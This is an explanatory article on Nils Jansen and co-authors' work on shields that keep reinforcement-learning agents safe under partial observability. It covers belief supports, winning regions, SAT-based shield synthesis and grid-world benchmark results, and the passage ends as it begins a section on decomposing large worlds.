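# Nils Jansen's work on shields for reinforcement learning under partial observability

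## Shields, partial observability and Jansen's part in the work

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A shield is a component that blocks any of the agent's actions that could lead to harm. Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses a mathematical model of a system to prove what it can and cannot do. Nils Jansen, a computer scientist at Ruhr University Bochum and Radboud University in Nijmegen, has worked on shields and their forerunners since about 2015. He and Sebastian Junges, Steven Carr, Sanjit Seshia and Ufuk Topcu extended shields to agents that cannot see the full state of their surroundings.

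### Harm during learning

At each step an RL agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Since the agent does not know beforehand which actions lead to high rewards, it has to try them, and early in training it often picks at random. In the Radboud University interview *Using data to make the world safer*, Jansen said of such an agent, "It can harm itself and its environment, because it tries all possible actions". Harmful actions do no real damage in a computer game or a simulator, but they do on a real drone.

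A large negative reward for crashing can teach an agent to avoid crashes, but the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. Even after training, an agent acting on the best of its knowledge may still choose an unsafe action, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article that Jansen co-wrote for Communications of the ACM. Other methods track safety costs separately and penalise the agent for exceeding a set limit. These often work well in practice, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

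### A robot that sees one metre

Much of RL theory assumes that the agent knows the current state, but robots often do not. For example, a delivery robot whose sensor reaches one metre might start up in either of two corridors that look alike at that range. Each corridor has a door one step ahead. The east door leads to the charging room, and the west door leads to an open stairwell. A forward move brings the robot to the door four times in five in the east corridor, but only two times in five in the west corridor, because the floor there is waxed. Otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it was.

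The standard model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and the observation that goes with each state. The agent receives the observation and never the state. What it can work out is a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in, given its history. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, the earlier of the two main papers on shields for such agents, define the update after action a and observation z as

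b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / P(z | b, a)

for every state s′ that produces observation z, and zero for every other state. The denominator is the total probability of observing z. The robot begins with a belief of one half for each corridor. It drives forward and sees the door. That outcome had probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by way of the east corridor and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by way of the west, so its belief in the east corridor rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

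If charging earns 10 points and a fall loses 10, going through the door earns the robot about 3.3 points on average, so a policy that maximizes the expected points from this choice alone will go through. A reach-avoid specification forbids this. It names a set of states to reach and a set of states to avoid, and a policy satisfies it if the probability of ever entering an avoid state is exactly zero and the probability of eventually entering a reach state is exactly one. A one-third chance of entering the stairwell violates the specification, as would a chance of one in a million. Only the set of states the robot may be in matters, not how likely each one is, and the later theory builds on this.

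The robot does have a policy that meets the specification. It drives on to the end of the corridor, where it sees a window if it is in the east corridor and a blank wall if it is in the west one, and then either returns to the door or goes round to the other corridor. The wheels could slip for ever, but the probability of that is zero, so the literature says that the robot reaches the goal "almost surely". The policy needs memory because the robot observes exactly the same thing on both visits to the door but has to go in only on the second. An agent that can see the state needs no memory to meet a specification of this kind.

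### Where the shield sits

A shield for this robot would remove "go through the door" from its options until the robot can tell from the window where it is. There are two ways to attach a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from before each decision. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described both in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

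The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield matters more for learning than for safety. A pre-shield is easy to add to several common RL algorithms because they have "masked" versions, which accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Without a masked version, adding one can be hard. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But it complicates learning, because when the shield replaces the agent's action, it is unclear which of the two actions should be credited with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Under either rule the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent's final policy may still contain unsafe choices. The 2025 article recommends assigning the reward to the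 action that the environment carried out.

The two kinds of shield are formally closely related. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) obtain a pre-shield from any post-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Jansen's work with Carr, Junges and Topcu uses pre-shields.

### From traffic lights to hidden states

Shields began in hardware. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, used them to enforce a few critical properties on designs too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may handle pedestrians, weather and rush hours, but the shield only has to ensure that both roads never get green together, that both get red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that green never switches from one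 road to the other without a red phase between. A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy these properties but be useless, so Bloem and colleagues also required minimum interference, which means the shield changes the controller's output only when it must and as little as it can.

Alshiekh and colleagues carried both requirements over to RL in a 2018 AAAI conference paper. (The 2025 article credits RL shields to a 2017 journal paper by Könighofer and others; the two groups overlap.) The shield in the 2018 paper comes from a game between the agent and its environment. The environment may do anything that a coarse model of it permits, and the shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must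 keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to its limit. The agent learns to save energy, while the shield contains no information about energy use.

Jansen had reached a similar idea by a different route. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) considered a robot that has to cross a grid without meeting a janitor who wanders at random, and that learns the penalty for each move only by making it. They computed a set of safe policies beforehand and let the robot explore within that set. Because "safe" meant that the probability of a bad outcome stayed under a threshold, actions that were each acceptable alone could be unsafe together. In one of their examples, the threshold is 0.3 and two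 actions in different states are each acceptable alone, but a policy that takes both reaches the bad state with probability 0.36.

The same problem affects the shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), also by Jansen and co-authors, which allow an action if its risk is close enough to that of the safest action available. The 2025 article gives a simple example. An agent can take an action with a one-in-ten chance of disaster at each of four steps, and the limit on total risk is one in ten. A shield that checks at each step only whether the agent could act safely from then on will allow the risky action every time, for a total risk of about 34 percent. Heck and colleagues, including Junges, have since proved that no shield for probabilistic thresholds can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Classical shields, which tolerate no risk,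 can do both. The reach-avoid specifications in the two later papers count as classical because they use probabilities of zero and one.

These earlier shields all worked with a visible state. The water-tank shield reads the level, and in the robot example the positions of the robot and the janitor are both known. Outside this line of work, Nam and Alur had handled partial observability but left out chance. Junges, Jansen and Seshia handled both in a 2021 paper at the Computer Aided Verification conference, with Junges, then at Berkeley, as first author. They contributed a way to compute, with a SAT solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints), a large collection of situations from which the agent can still meet the specification, and a shield that keeps the agent inside that collection. They tested the shield by letting an agent explore under its restrictions.

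In the second paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) turned to deep learning. They combined these existing shields with several current deep RL algorithms and measured the effects on safety and learning. Carr is first author, followed by Jansen, Junges and Topcu. For comparison, they also introduced a state estimator, which shows the agent what states it may be in without blocking any actions. They give the example of a light switch that is safe to use in most situations but disastrous during a gas leak. An estimator helps the agent tell these situations apart, but the agent still has to learn what happens when it flicks the switch.

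The public report on Jansen's European grant, CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, calls the 2023 paper the first approach to safe and shielded RL under partial observability. This slightly overstates its novelty, since the 2021 paper already had a shield for POMDPs. The 2023 paper claims more narrowly, and more accurately, that to its authors' knowledge nobody had integrated shielding with deep RL in this setting.

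### What Jansen argues for

According to Ruhr University Bochum, Jansen earned his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University, moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016 and to Radboud University in 2017, and has held the chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods in Bochum since November 2023. He has also been a full professor at Radboud since 1 September 2025, according to the university's announcement, *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*.

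The 2025 article by Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Stefan Pranger gives the fullest statement of the position behind the work. They start from a division of labour between neural networks and symbolic methods. Neural networks learn excellent approximations of poorly understood functions, and no other method matches their performance, but they give no guarantees. Symbolic methods, which deduce consequences from an explicit model, perform less well but give guarantees. In a shielded agent, the symbolic part can block actions that the network proposes.

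The safety specification should therefore be independent of the learning objective. If the robot at the stairwell only receives a negative reward for falling, a large enough reward on the other side of the door outweighs it, and somebody has to guess the right penalty. A separate specification cannot be traded off against reward. The separation also keeps the shield's model small, because the model can omit details irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's delivery address.

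The article supports this with two demonstrations on simulated drones, both with fully observable states. In the first, an adversarial second drone may try to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated safety, and it learned in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent needed to earn a similar reward. In the second, wind may push the drone off course, and the article compares shields that tolerate a risk of 0, 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps. With the zero-risk shield, the drone took the longest route, all the way round a building, and ended with a lower reward. Agents under the other two shields learned faster and earned more reward than either that agent or the unshielded one. The two POMDP papers also require zero risk, so the same loss of reward could well occur there.

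Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Pranger acknowledge that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can ensure that a camera classifies an object correctly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues go further, arguing that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true in practice. The shields for POMDPs require somewhat less knowledge, since they need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

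Jansen's own texts centre on uncertainty. In the abstract of *Safe Learning Systems*, a TU Dortmund lecture for January 2026, he writes that most autonomous systems have not yet adopted RL because they operate in unfamiliar environments, and that this lack of knowledge is a problem for the rigorous methods that could make them safe. Jansen (2023), in *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, lists handling uncertainty as an open challenge, alongside high-dimensional problems and guarantees in continuous spaces, and names sensor limitations as the source of partial observability. He wants learning from data to be tightly integrated with verification.

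The 2025 article discusses partial observability briefly and rather cautiously. It states that computing policies for POMDPs is hard or even undecidable, but that one can potentially still compute a conservative shield, which allows only some of the safe actions. It cites the 2023 paper as evidence that this works on non-trivial examples and may speed up learning.

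## What the theorems guarantee, and under which assumptions

Jansen and his co-authors prove that a shielded agent in a POMDP never enters a bad state and, under an extra condition on its policy, eventually reaches the goal. Both proofs build on the point from the corridor example that only the set of states the agent may be in matters, not how likely each one is.

### From beliefs to belief supports

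A belief support is the set of states to which a belief gives positive probability. Junges and colleagues start from a result in earlier work on games with imperfect information: if some policy meets a reach-avoid specification from one belief, some policy also meets it from every other belief with the same support. To see why, fix a policy that chooses actions from the history of observations and actions. Its probability of ever entering a bad state from belief b is

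Pr_b(bad) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr_s(bad)

where Pr_s(bad) is the probability if the agent really starts in state s. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is zero only if Pr_s(bad) is zero for every state in the support. Changing the weights b(s) makes no difference as long as none of them becomes zero or stops being zero. The same goes for reaching the goal, because a weighted average of probabilities equals one only if each of them does. With a limit of, say, 5 percent, the weights would matter.

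This replaces infinitely many beliefs with a finite number of supports, though the number can be very large: n states that look alike have 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. Updating a support takes no probabilities either. After action a and observation z, the support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : s′ produces z, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

When the corridor robot drives forward and sees a door, its belief support consists of the two door positions, whether its wheels grip with probability 0.8 or 0.01.

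A support is winning if some policy meets the specification from it. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that works for all the states in a set works for any subset of them. The union of two winning supports may not be winning. Suppose the goal is behind the left door and a trap is behind the right door in one state, the two are swapped in another state, and the agent cannot tell the states apart. Each state alone is a winning support, but their union is not.

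### Three cells that look alike

Junges and colleagues illustrate their method with a small maze, known in the POMDP literature as the cheese maze:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The agent moves one cell at a time and observes only which directions have neighbouring cells. Cells 6, 7 and 8 each have a neighbour to the north and one to the south, so they look alike. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are traps.

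The shield allows an action in a support only if every support that could come next, whatever the agent observes, lies in the winning region. For the middle row this gives:

| Support | North leads to | South leads to | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 7, 8} | {1}, {3} or {5} | a trap from 6 or 8 | north |
| {6, 7} | {1} or {3} | a trap from 6 | north |
| {6} | {1} | a trap | north |
| {7} | {3} | the goal | north and south |

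An agent with support {6, 7} has to go north even if it is 99.9 percent certain that it is in cell 7. The detour is short because cells 1, 3 and 5 all look different, which lets the agent identify its cell after one move north. If it is in cell 3 and moves back south, its support is {7} and the shield lets it continue to the goal.

The agent needs memory here, as the corridor robot does at its door, and the support provides it. Junges and colleagues point out that no policy based only on the current observation wins from {6, 8}, since it would have to go north in those two cells and would therefore also go north in cell 7.

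### Avoiding the traps and reaching the goal

Every policy that obeys the shield is guaranteed to avoid bad states, provided that the agent starts in a winning support. The policy can be random, half-trained or a neural network with a long memory. No support in the winning region contains a bad state, and no allowed action leads out of the region, so the agent stays safe at every step.

For this guarantee alone, the region only has to be free of deadlocks, meaning that each support in it has at least one action that is certain to stay inside the region. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield computed only for avoiding bad states may end up blocking every action, and they use shields for reach-avoid specifications instead. To guarantee reaching the goal, the region must also be "productive", meaning that each support in it has a finite path to the goal using only actions that cannot lead out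 of the region. In the maze, the supports {1} and {6} together form a region without deadlocks, since the agent can move back and forth between the two cells forever. But the region is not productive, because the agent cannot reach cell 10 without leaving it.

Even with a productive region, an agent can obey the shield and never reach the goal. For example, an agent that always goes north from cell 7 and south from cell 3 never meets a trap, but never reaches the goal either. The theorem on reaching the goal therefore applies only to fair policies, which keep trying every allowed action in any support that recurs for ever. Junges and colleagues sketch a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fair policy could fail to reach the goal for ever. Since there are finitely many supports, at least one would recur for ever, and a path of allowed actions leads from it to the goal. The agent would keep trying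 the first action on that path, so the next support on the path would also recur, and so on up to the goal.

Both papers define a shield slightly too loosely for this theorem. Their formal definitions require every allowed action to stay in the region, but they do not require the shield to allow every action that stays there. A shield that allowed only north in support {7} would fit the definitions, but no policy could reach cell 10 under it. The theorem requires a shield that leaves a path to the goal open, such as the rule above, which allows every action that stays in a productive region.

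The guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent takes. If the agent is equally likely to start in cell 6, 7 or 8 and picks at random among the allowed actions, it needs about 34 moves on average, while the shortest safe route takes three to five. An agent that rarely tries south in cell 7 can take far longer. Carr and colleagues state this limitation and note that one can also compute shields for specifications with a deadline, which guarantee a finite number of steps.

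Most RL policies are fair during training because they choose partly at random. After training, developers commonly switch off the randomness and have the agent always take the action it rates highest. If a poorly trained agent rates north highest in cell 7 and south highest in cell 3, it will go back and forth between them forever. It is still guaranteed to avoid the traps, but no longer guaranteed to reach the goal. Könighofer and colleagues make a similar assumption when they discuss goals in their 2025 article, where a shield can keep a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but the drone must still explore now and then to arrive at all.

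### What the model has to get right

A partial model lists the possible transitions without their probabilities or rewards. Carr and colleagues prove how closely this list has to match reality, and the answer differs between the two guarantees. Write P for the true transition probabilities and P′ for those in the model. For a reach-avoid shield, the model must contain exactly the true set of transitions:

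P(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

For a shield that only has to avoid bad states, one direction is enough:

if P(s′ | s, a) > 0, then P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

The model may thus contain transitions that never happen, but it must not miss any that do. (The sentence with which Carr and colleagues introduce this theorem has the condition the wrong way round. Their formal definition is correct.)

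Suppose an agent going north from cell 6 slides back into the trap once in 10,000 tries. If the model leaves this out, the shield allows the move and the agent sometimes ends up in the trap. If the model includes a slide that never happens, the shield treats cell 6 as lost and stops the agent from entering it from cell 1, which is stricter than necessary but safe. Extra transitions can also put too many states into the support, but this too only makes the shield stricter, because an action that is safe for a support is safe for every subset of it.

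Extra transitions in the model can, however, invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. For example, the model may include a door between cells 7 and 10 that sometimes sticks, so that going south leads either to cell 10 or back to cell 7. If the real door is locked, a fair agent will keep trying it forever, safely but without ever getting through.

Both theorems also assume that the model has the right states, the right starting support and the right observations for each state. If the real sensor gives the same reading in two places but the model assigns them different observations, neither theorem applies.

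### Estimating the model from data

Someone has to supply the list of possible transitions, because data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If an agent has tried an action 3,000 times without slipping, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a slip is below about one in a thousand, but not that it is zero. Jansen's recent work on building shields from data therefore still takes this list as given and estimates only the probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not yet apply to POMDPs.

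Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset without trying anything itself. They replace each unknown probability with an interval around its estimate. The margin on either side is

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the action occurs in that state in the data, and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. In a model with 800 transitions and an overall confidence of 90 percent, 100 occurrences give a margin of 0.22, and 10,000 give 0.022. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and allows an action only if the agent could still keep its risk below a chosen threshold.

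This guarantee is weaker than the one for POMDPs because it holds only with the chosen confidence and covers only the risk from the current state onwards, so small risks can add up over time. Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their experiments 1,000 times. Shielding helped most with small datasets. In a Pacman maze with two ghosts, the worst 1 percent of runs with a shield scored better on average than all the runs without one.

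In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found that learning during exploration is harder. Their agent starts with almost no knowledge of the probabilities, and by default it recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes from what it has seen. At first, a cautious shield blocks many harmless actions because there is no data about them, and the agent can't collect that data without trying them. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5 percent of its steps and chooses at random among all actions, so it can cause harm during training.

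In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 3.9 percent of episodes with the default shield and 99.2 percent without a shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 percent. When no action meets the threshold, this shield falls back on the safest actions available, which it did most of the time in the aircraft task.

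### When zero risk is too much to ask

The slide in cell 6 also shows the problem with requiring the probability of ending in a trap to be exactly zero. If going north from cells 6 and 8 carries even a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a trap, the support {6, 7, 8} is no longer winning. Going south is worse, but the specification does not distinguish between the two, and no shield exists for an agent that starts with that support. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that cannot rule out colliding with other aircraft that behave very erratically. Occasional sensor failures can also make zero risk impossible to guarantee.

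A probabilistic shield allows some risk. Könighofer and colleagues prefer the version in the earlier example of four risky steps, which can exceed its limit because it does not count the risks the agent has already taken. This version calculates risk over only a fixed number of future steps, because an event with a small probability at every step will almost surely happen eventually if the agent runs forever.

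Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that remembers past risks, can always both keep within a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof covers every limit strictly between zero and one, and uses an example with five states. Suppose an agent enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, each room has one harmless action and one that leads to disaster, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action only in room 1 has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it is safe by this standard, as is a policy that takes it only in room 2. A policy that takes it in both rooms has a risk of one.

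Suppose the agent is in room 1 and chooses the disastrous action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that would have been careful in room 2. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the disastrous action in room 2 to keep the total within the limit, which interferes with the policy that is careful in room 1. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in a room it never entered, which no record of the past contains.

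Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield is built for the worst case in the other room and here allows only harmless actions. An optimistic shield is built for the best case and allows disaster in both rooms, so it can break the limit. Their "saturated" shield lies between these two and could, for example, permit the disastrous action in room 1 and never in room 2. It keeps to the limit and could not allow any additional policy without breaking that limit, but somebody or something has to choose the room where the disastrous action is permitted.

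The benefit of tolerating some risk depends on the task. In one experiment, an agent that ignored safety moved through a slippery corridor with a pit. A zero-risk shield allowed only 2 percent of its choices, while a shield with a 20 percent risk limit allowed 97 percent and kept the actual risk at 12.5 percent. For a cautious agent in a power-management task, the zero-risk shield already allowed 98 percent of choices. All these experiments assume a fully visible state and known probabilities.

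With a risk limit of zero, the dilemma disappears, because every room must be free of risk by itself, regardless of what the agent would have done elsewhere. The same holds in a POMDP. If a policy meets a reach-avoid specification, every belief support it can reach is winning, so a shield that allows every action that stays in the maximal winning region never blocks that policy. A shield built on a smaller winning region keeps the agent just as safe, but it may block policies that meet the specification.

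## Computing a shield, and how far the computation scales

A shield needs a winning region, and most of the computation goes into finding it. After that, the shield only updates the belief support and does a few lookups at each step.

The direct method turns every belief support into a state of a new model and searches that model's graph. It finds the maximal winning region, but the new model can be enormous. One of the test worlds of Junges and colleagues, a six-by-six grid, has only 37 states but about a billion supports. Deciding whether an agent can win from a given support is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs. A winning policy may also need exponential memory.

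Many practical problems have much simpler winning policies, though, and one can look for those first.

### Searching for one simple policy

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, used a SAT solver to search for a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current observation. They showed that it matters only which actions such a policy may pick, not the probabilities with which it picks them. A policy can therefore be written as a list of yes-or-no values that a SAT solver can search for. The problem is hard in the worst case (it is NP-complete), but solvers handle many large problems of this type well.

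The formula has three groups of yes-or-no variables:

- **Chosen actions.** For each observation and action, one variable records whether the policy may take that action. It must have at least one action for every observation.
- **Reachable states.** For each state, one variable records whether the policy can get there. It is true for the starting states and false for the bad ones. If it is true for a state, it must also be true for every state that a chosen action could lead to from there.
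- **Ranking.** For each state and each number j up to a limit k, one variable records whether the policy has a path to the goal of at most j steps. Every reachable state must have a path of at most k steps.

The ranking forces progress by requiring only that some outcome of some chosen action brings the agent closer to the goal. This is enough because an agent that always has a path to the goal will, with probability one, eventually follow one to the end.

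In the maze, where the goal lies below cell 7 and the traps below cells 6 and 8, one memoryless policy wins from both cell 1 and cell 5. It goes east in cell 1, west in cell 5, and south in cells 3 and 7. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, so the policy must treat them the same way, and it picks east or west at random in both. The agent may wander along the top row but eventually reaches cell 3. The shortest path to the goal takes one step from cell 7, two from cell 3, three from cells 2 and 4, and four from cells 1 and 5. With k = 4 the solver finds this policy, and with k = 3 it reports that there is none.

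As explained in the previous section, no memoryless policy wins from {6, 8}. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also allowed policies with a few memory states, but the number of memory states and k must both be fixed before the search. If either is too small, the solver finds no policy, even if a winning one exists. If they are large, the formula becomes too big to solve.

With good settings the method is fast. In one test, a robot had to cross a grid with traps, in a model with 3,573 states. An older algorithm, which builds all the reachable belief supports, took 129 seconds. The SAT solver took 0.1 seconds to show that no memoryless policy wins and 0.6 seconds to find a winning policy with two memory states. It also solved a version with 39,273 states within the 30-minute limit, while the older algorithm failed on every grid larger than the 3,573-state one. But Chatterjee and colleagues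 had set k by inspecting each grid.

Another drawback for shielding is that the method produces a single policy for a single starting point. A shield that allowed only this policy would keep the agent safe but rule out better routes and leave it little to learn.

### Known policies as shortcuts

Junges and colleagues turned this search into a loop that builds up a large winning region. Their program keeps a store of winning supports, which at first contains only the goal. In each round, the solver looks for a simple policy that wins from at least one support not yet in the store. The program adds the supports from which the new policy wins, and later policies may switch to that policy when they reach one of these supports. The loop ends when the solver can't find another such policy.

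Each stored policy is like an extra action, a shortcut that takes the agent straight to the goal from the supports where the policy wins and straight into a trap from any other support. Adding shortcuts does not change which supports are winning, but it lets simple policies win from more of them.

Suppose the first round in the maze finds the policy for cells 1 and 5. The program stores {1}, {5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {7}, because the policy wins from every cell it can reach. In the second round, a policy for {6, 8} goes north and then takes the shortcut in cell 1 or cell 5. Cell 7 looks like cells 6 and 8, but the agent can still go south there because it has already switched to the stored policy. Going north also works from cell 7, through the shortcut in cell 3, so the region can grow to include {6, 7, 8}. The combined policy needs one bit of memory to record whether the agent has switched,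 but nobody had to specify this beforehand.

Junges and colleagues also removed the limit on path length. Each reachable state s gets a number R(s), and unless the policy takes a shortcut there, some chosen action must have a possible next state s′ with

R(s) > R(s′)

The numbers can be as large as necessary without lengthening the formula. This requires an SMT solver, which handles inequalities between numbers as well as yes-or-no variables.

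The final version of the algorithm uses extra variables to record where the policy switches and to which stored policy. Adding shortcut actions to the model instead would mean rebuilding the formula in every round. States that look alike must use the same shortcut. The policy can also take one action before switching, which helps in worlds where nearly everything looks the same, because the agent can change its behaviour without seeing anything new. Two further steps reduce calls to the solver. First, a quick graph search finds states from which even an agent with full sight would lose, as well as some supports that are easy to win from. Second, after each success, the program keeps the new policy's choices fixed and has the solver extend the policy to more states.

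Junges and colleagues prove that the store is a productive winning region after every round. A user can therefore stop the program at any time and still get a correct shield, though a stricter one than a longer run would have produced.

The final region may not be maximal, because some supports require more memory than this kind of policy has. For example, take two rooms, A and B, that look alike. In room A, the left button leads to room B and the right one is fatal. In room B, the left button is fatal, and the right one leads to the goal half the time and back to room A otherwise. An agent that knows it starts in room A wins by alternating left and right. But no memoryless policy wins, and shortcuts do not help, since each room requires a stored policy for the other. Giving the policy an extra bit of memory from the start solves this case. With enough memory the algorithm finds every winning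 support, but each extra bit doubles the size of the model.

### Twelve grid worlds

Junges and colleagues tested the algorithm on two instances from each of six families of grid worlds:

- **Rocks:** a robot has to collect a valuable rock and bring it to a drop-off zone. Each of the two rocks may be valuable or dangerous, and the robot can find out by sampling it from an adjacent cell.
- **Refuel:** a rover has to travel from one corner to another around an obstacle, recharging on the way. It has only noisy information about its position and battery.
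- **Evade:** a robot has to reach its destination without being caught by a faster agent. It sees only nearby cells, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving.
- **Avoid:** a robot has to keep its distance from patrols that follow known routes at uncertain speeds.
- **Intercept:** a robot has to meet another agent before it leaves through one of two exits. The robot sees nearby cells and a corridor in the middle.
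- **Obstacle:** a robot has to find the exit of a grid with fixed traps. Its starting point and movements are uncertain, and it observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit.

Each run used one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table gives the preprint's times in seconds. The first number after each name is the width of the grid. The second, if any, is the battery capacity in Refuel and the robot's range of vision in Evade and Intercept. A dash means the method gave no result.

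| World | States | Belief supports | Supports in final region | Final region | First policy | One-shot, tuned | One-shot, preset | Exact model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | – | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | – | – | – |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
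| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 | 2 | <1 | 37 | – |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | – | – |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | – | – |
| Avoid(6,3) | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | – | – |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | – | – |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 | 11 | 8 | 28 | – |
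| Intercept(7,2) | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 86 | 2 | 1 | 18 | – |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 | <1 | 1 | – | 6 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 | <1 | 195 | – | – |

In all twelve worlds, the new algorithm ran until it found nothing more to add, which took between 2 and 753 seconds. Rocks(6) took longest, with 13,650 calls to the solver. The number of supports does not predict the running time well. Obstacle(8) and Avoid(7,4) have about the same number of supports, but Obstacle(8) took 30 seconds, while Avoid(7,4), whose model has 200 times as many states, took 745.

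The one-shot method of Chatterjee and colleagues finds only one policy for the starting position, so its times are comparable with those in the "first policy" column, where the new algorithm stopped as soon as it had such a policy. With preset parameters of two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps, the one-shot method succeeded in only four worlds and was slower in all four. (Junges and colleagues write that these settings give results for most of the benchmarks, which their own table contradicts.)

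They also searched by hand for the best parameters for each world and did not count that time. With these parameters, the one-shot method solved eleven worlds and was faster than the new algorithm in five, including both versions of Evade. A memoryless policy is enough there, and the new algorithm also found one with its first call to the solver, but its more complex formula took longer to solve. In Obstacle(8), the one-shot method needed five memory states and took 195 seconds, while the new algorithm took less than one second.

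Stopping at the first policy can make the shield much stricter. In Rocks(6), the region at that point had 1.8 × 10¹³ supports, less than a trillionth of the final number. In Evade(6,2), it already had about half of the final number.

Exact model checking, the direct method with a compressed representation of the supports, finished in only three worlds. Junges and colleagues report that their final regions matched the maximal ones in these benchmarks, but within the reported limits they could check this only in those three. In Rocks(6), Evade and Avoid, the region contains nearly all supports, so it cannot be missing many. In Refuel(7,7), Intercept and Obstacle(8), it contains only a small fraction of them, and the table does not show that it is maximal.

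### Splitting the world into parts

Three later papers, none co-authored by Jansen, extend such shields to larger worlds or to several agents. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) computed shields for agents that plan by simulating thousands of possible futures before each move. They split a grid into rooms and applied the 2021 algorithm to each room separately. The model of a room also includes the cells outside it that the robot can reach in one move. The computation starts in the room with the goal and extends the winning region one room at a time. In a neighbouring room, an exit counts as a local goal if it leads into the winning region already found next door.

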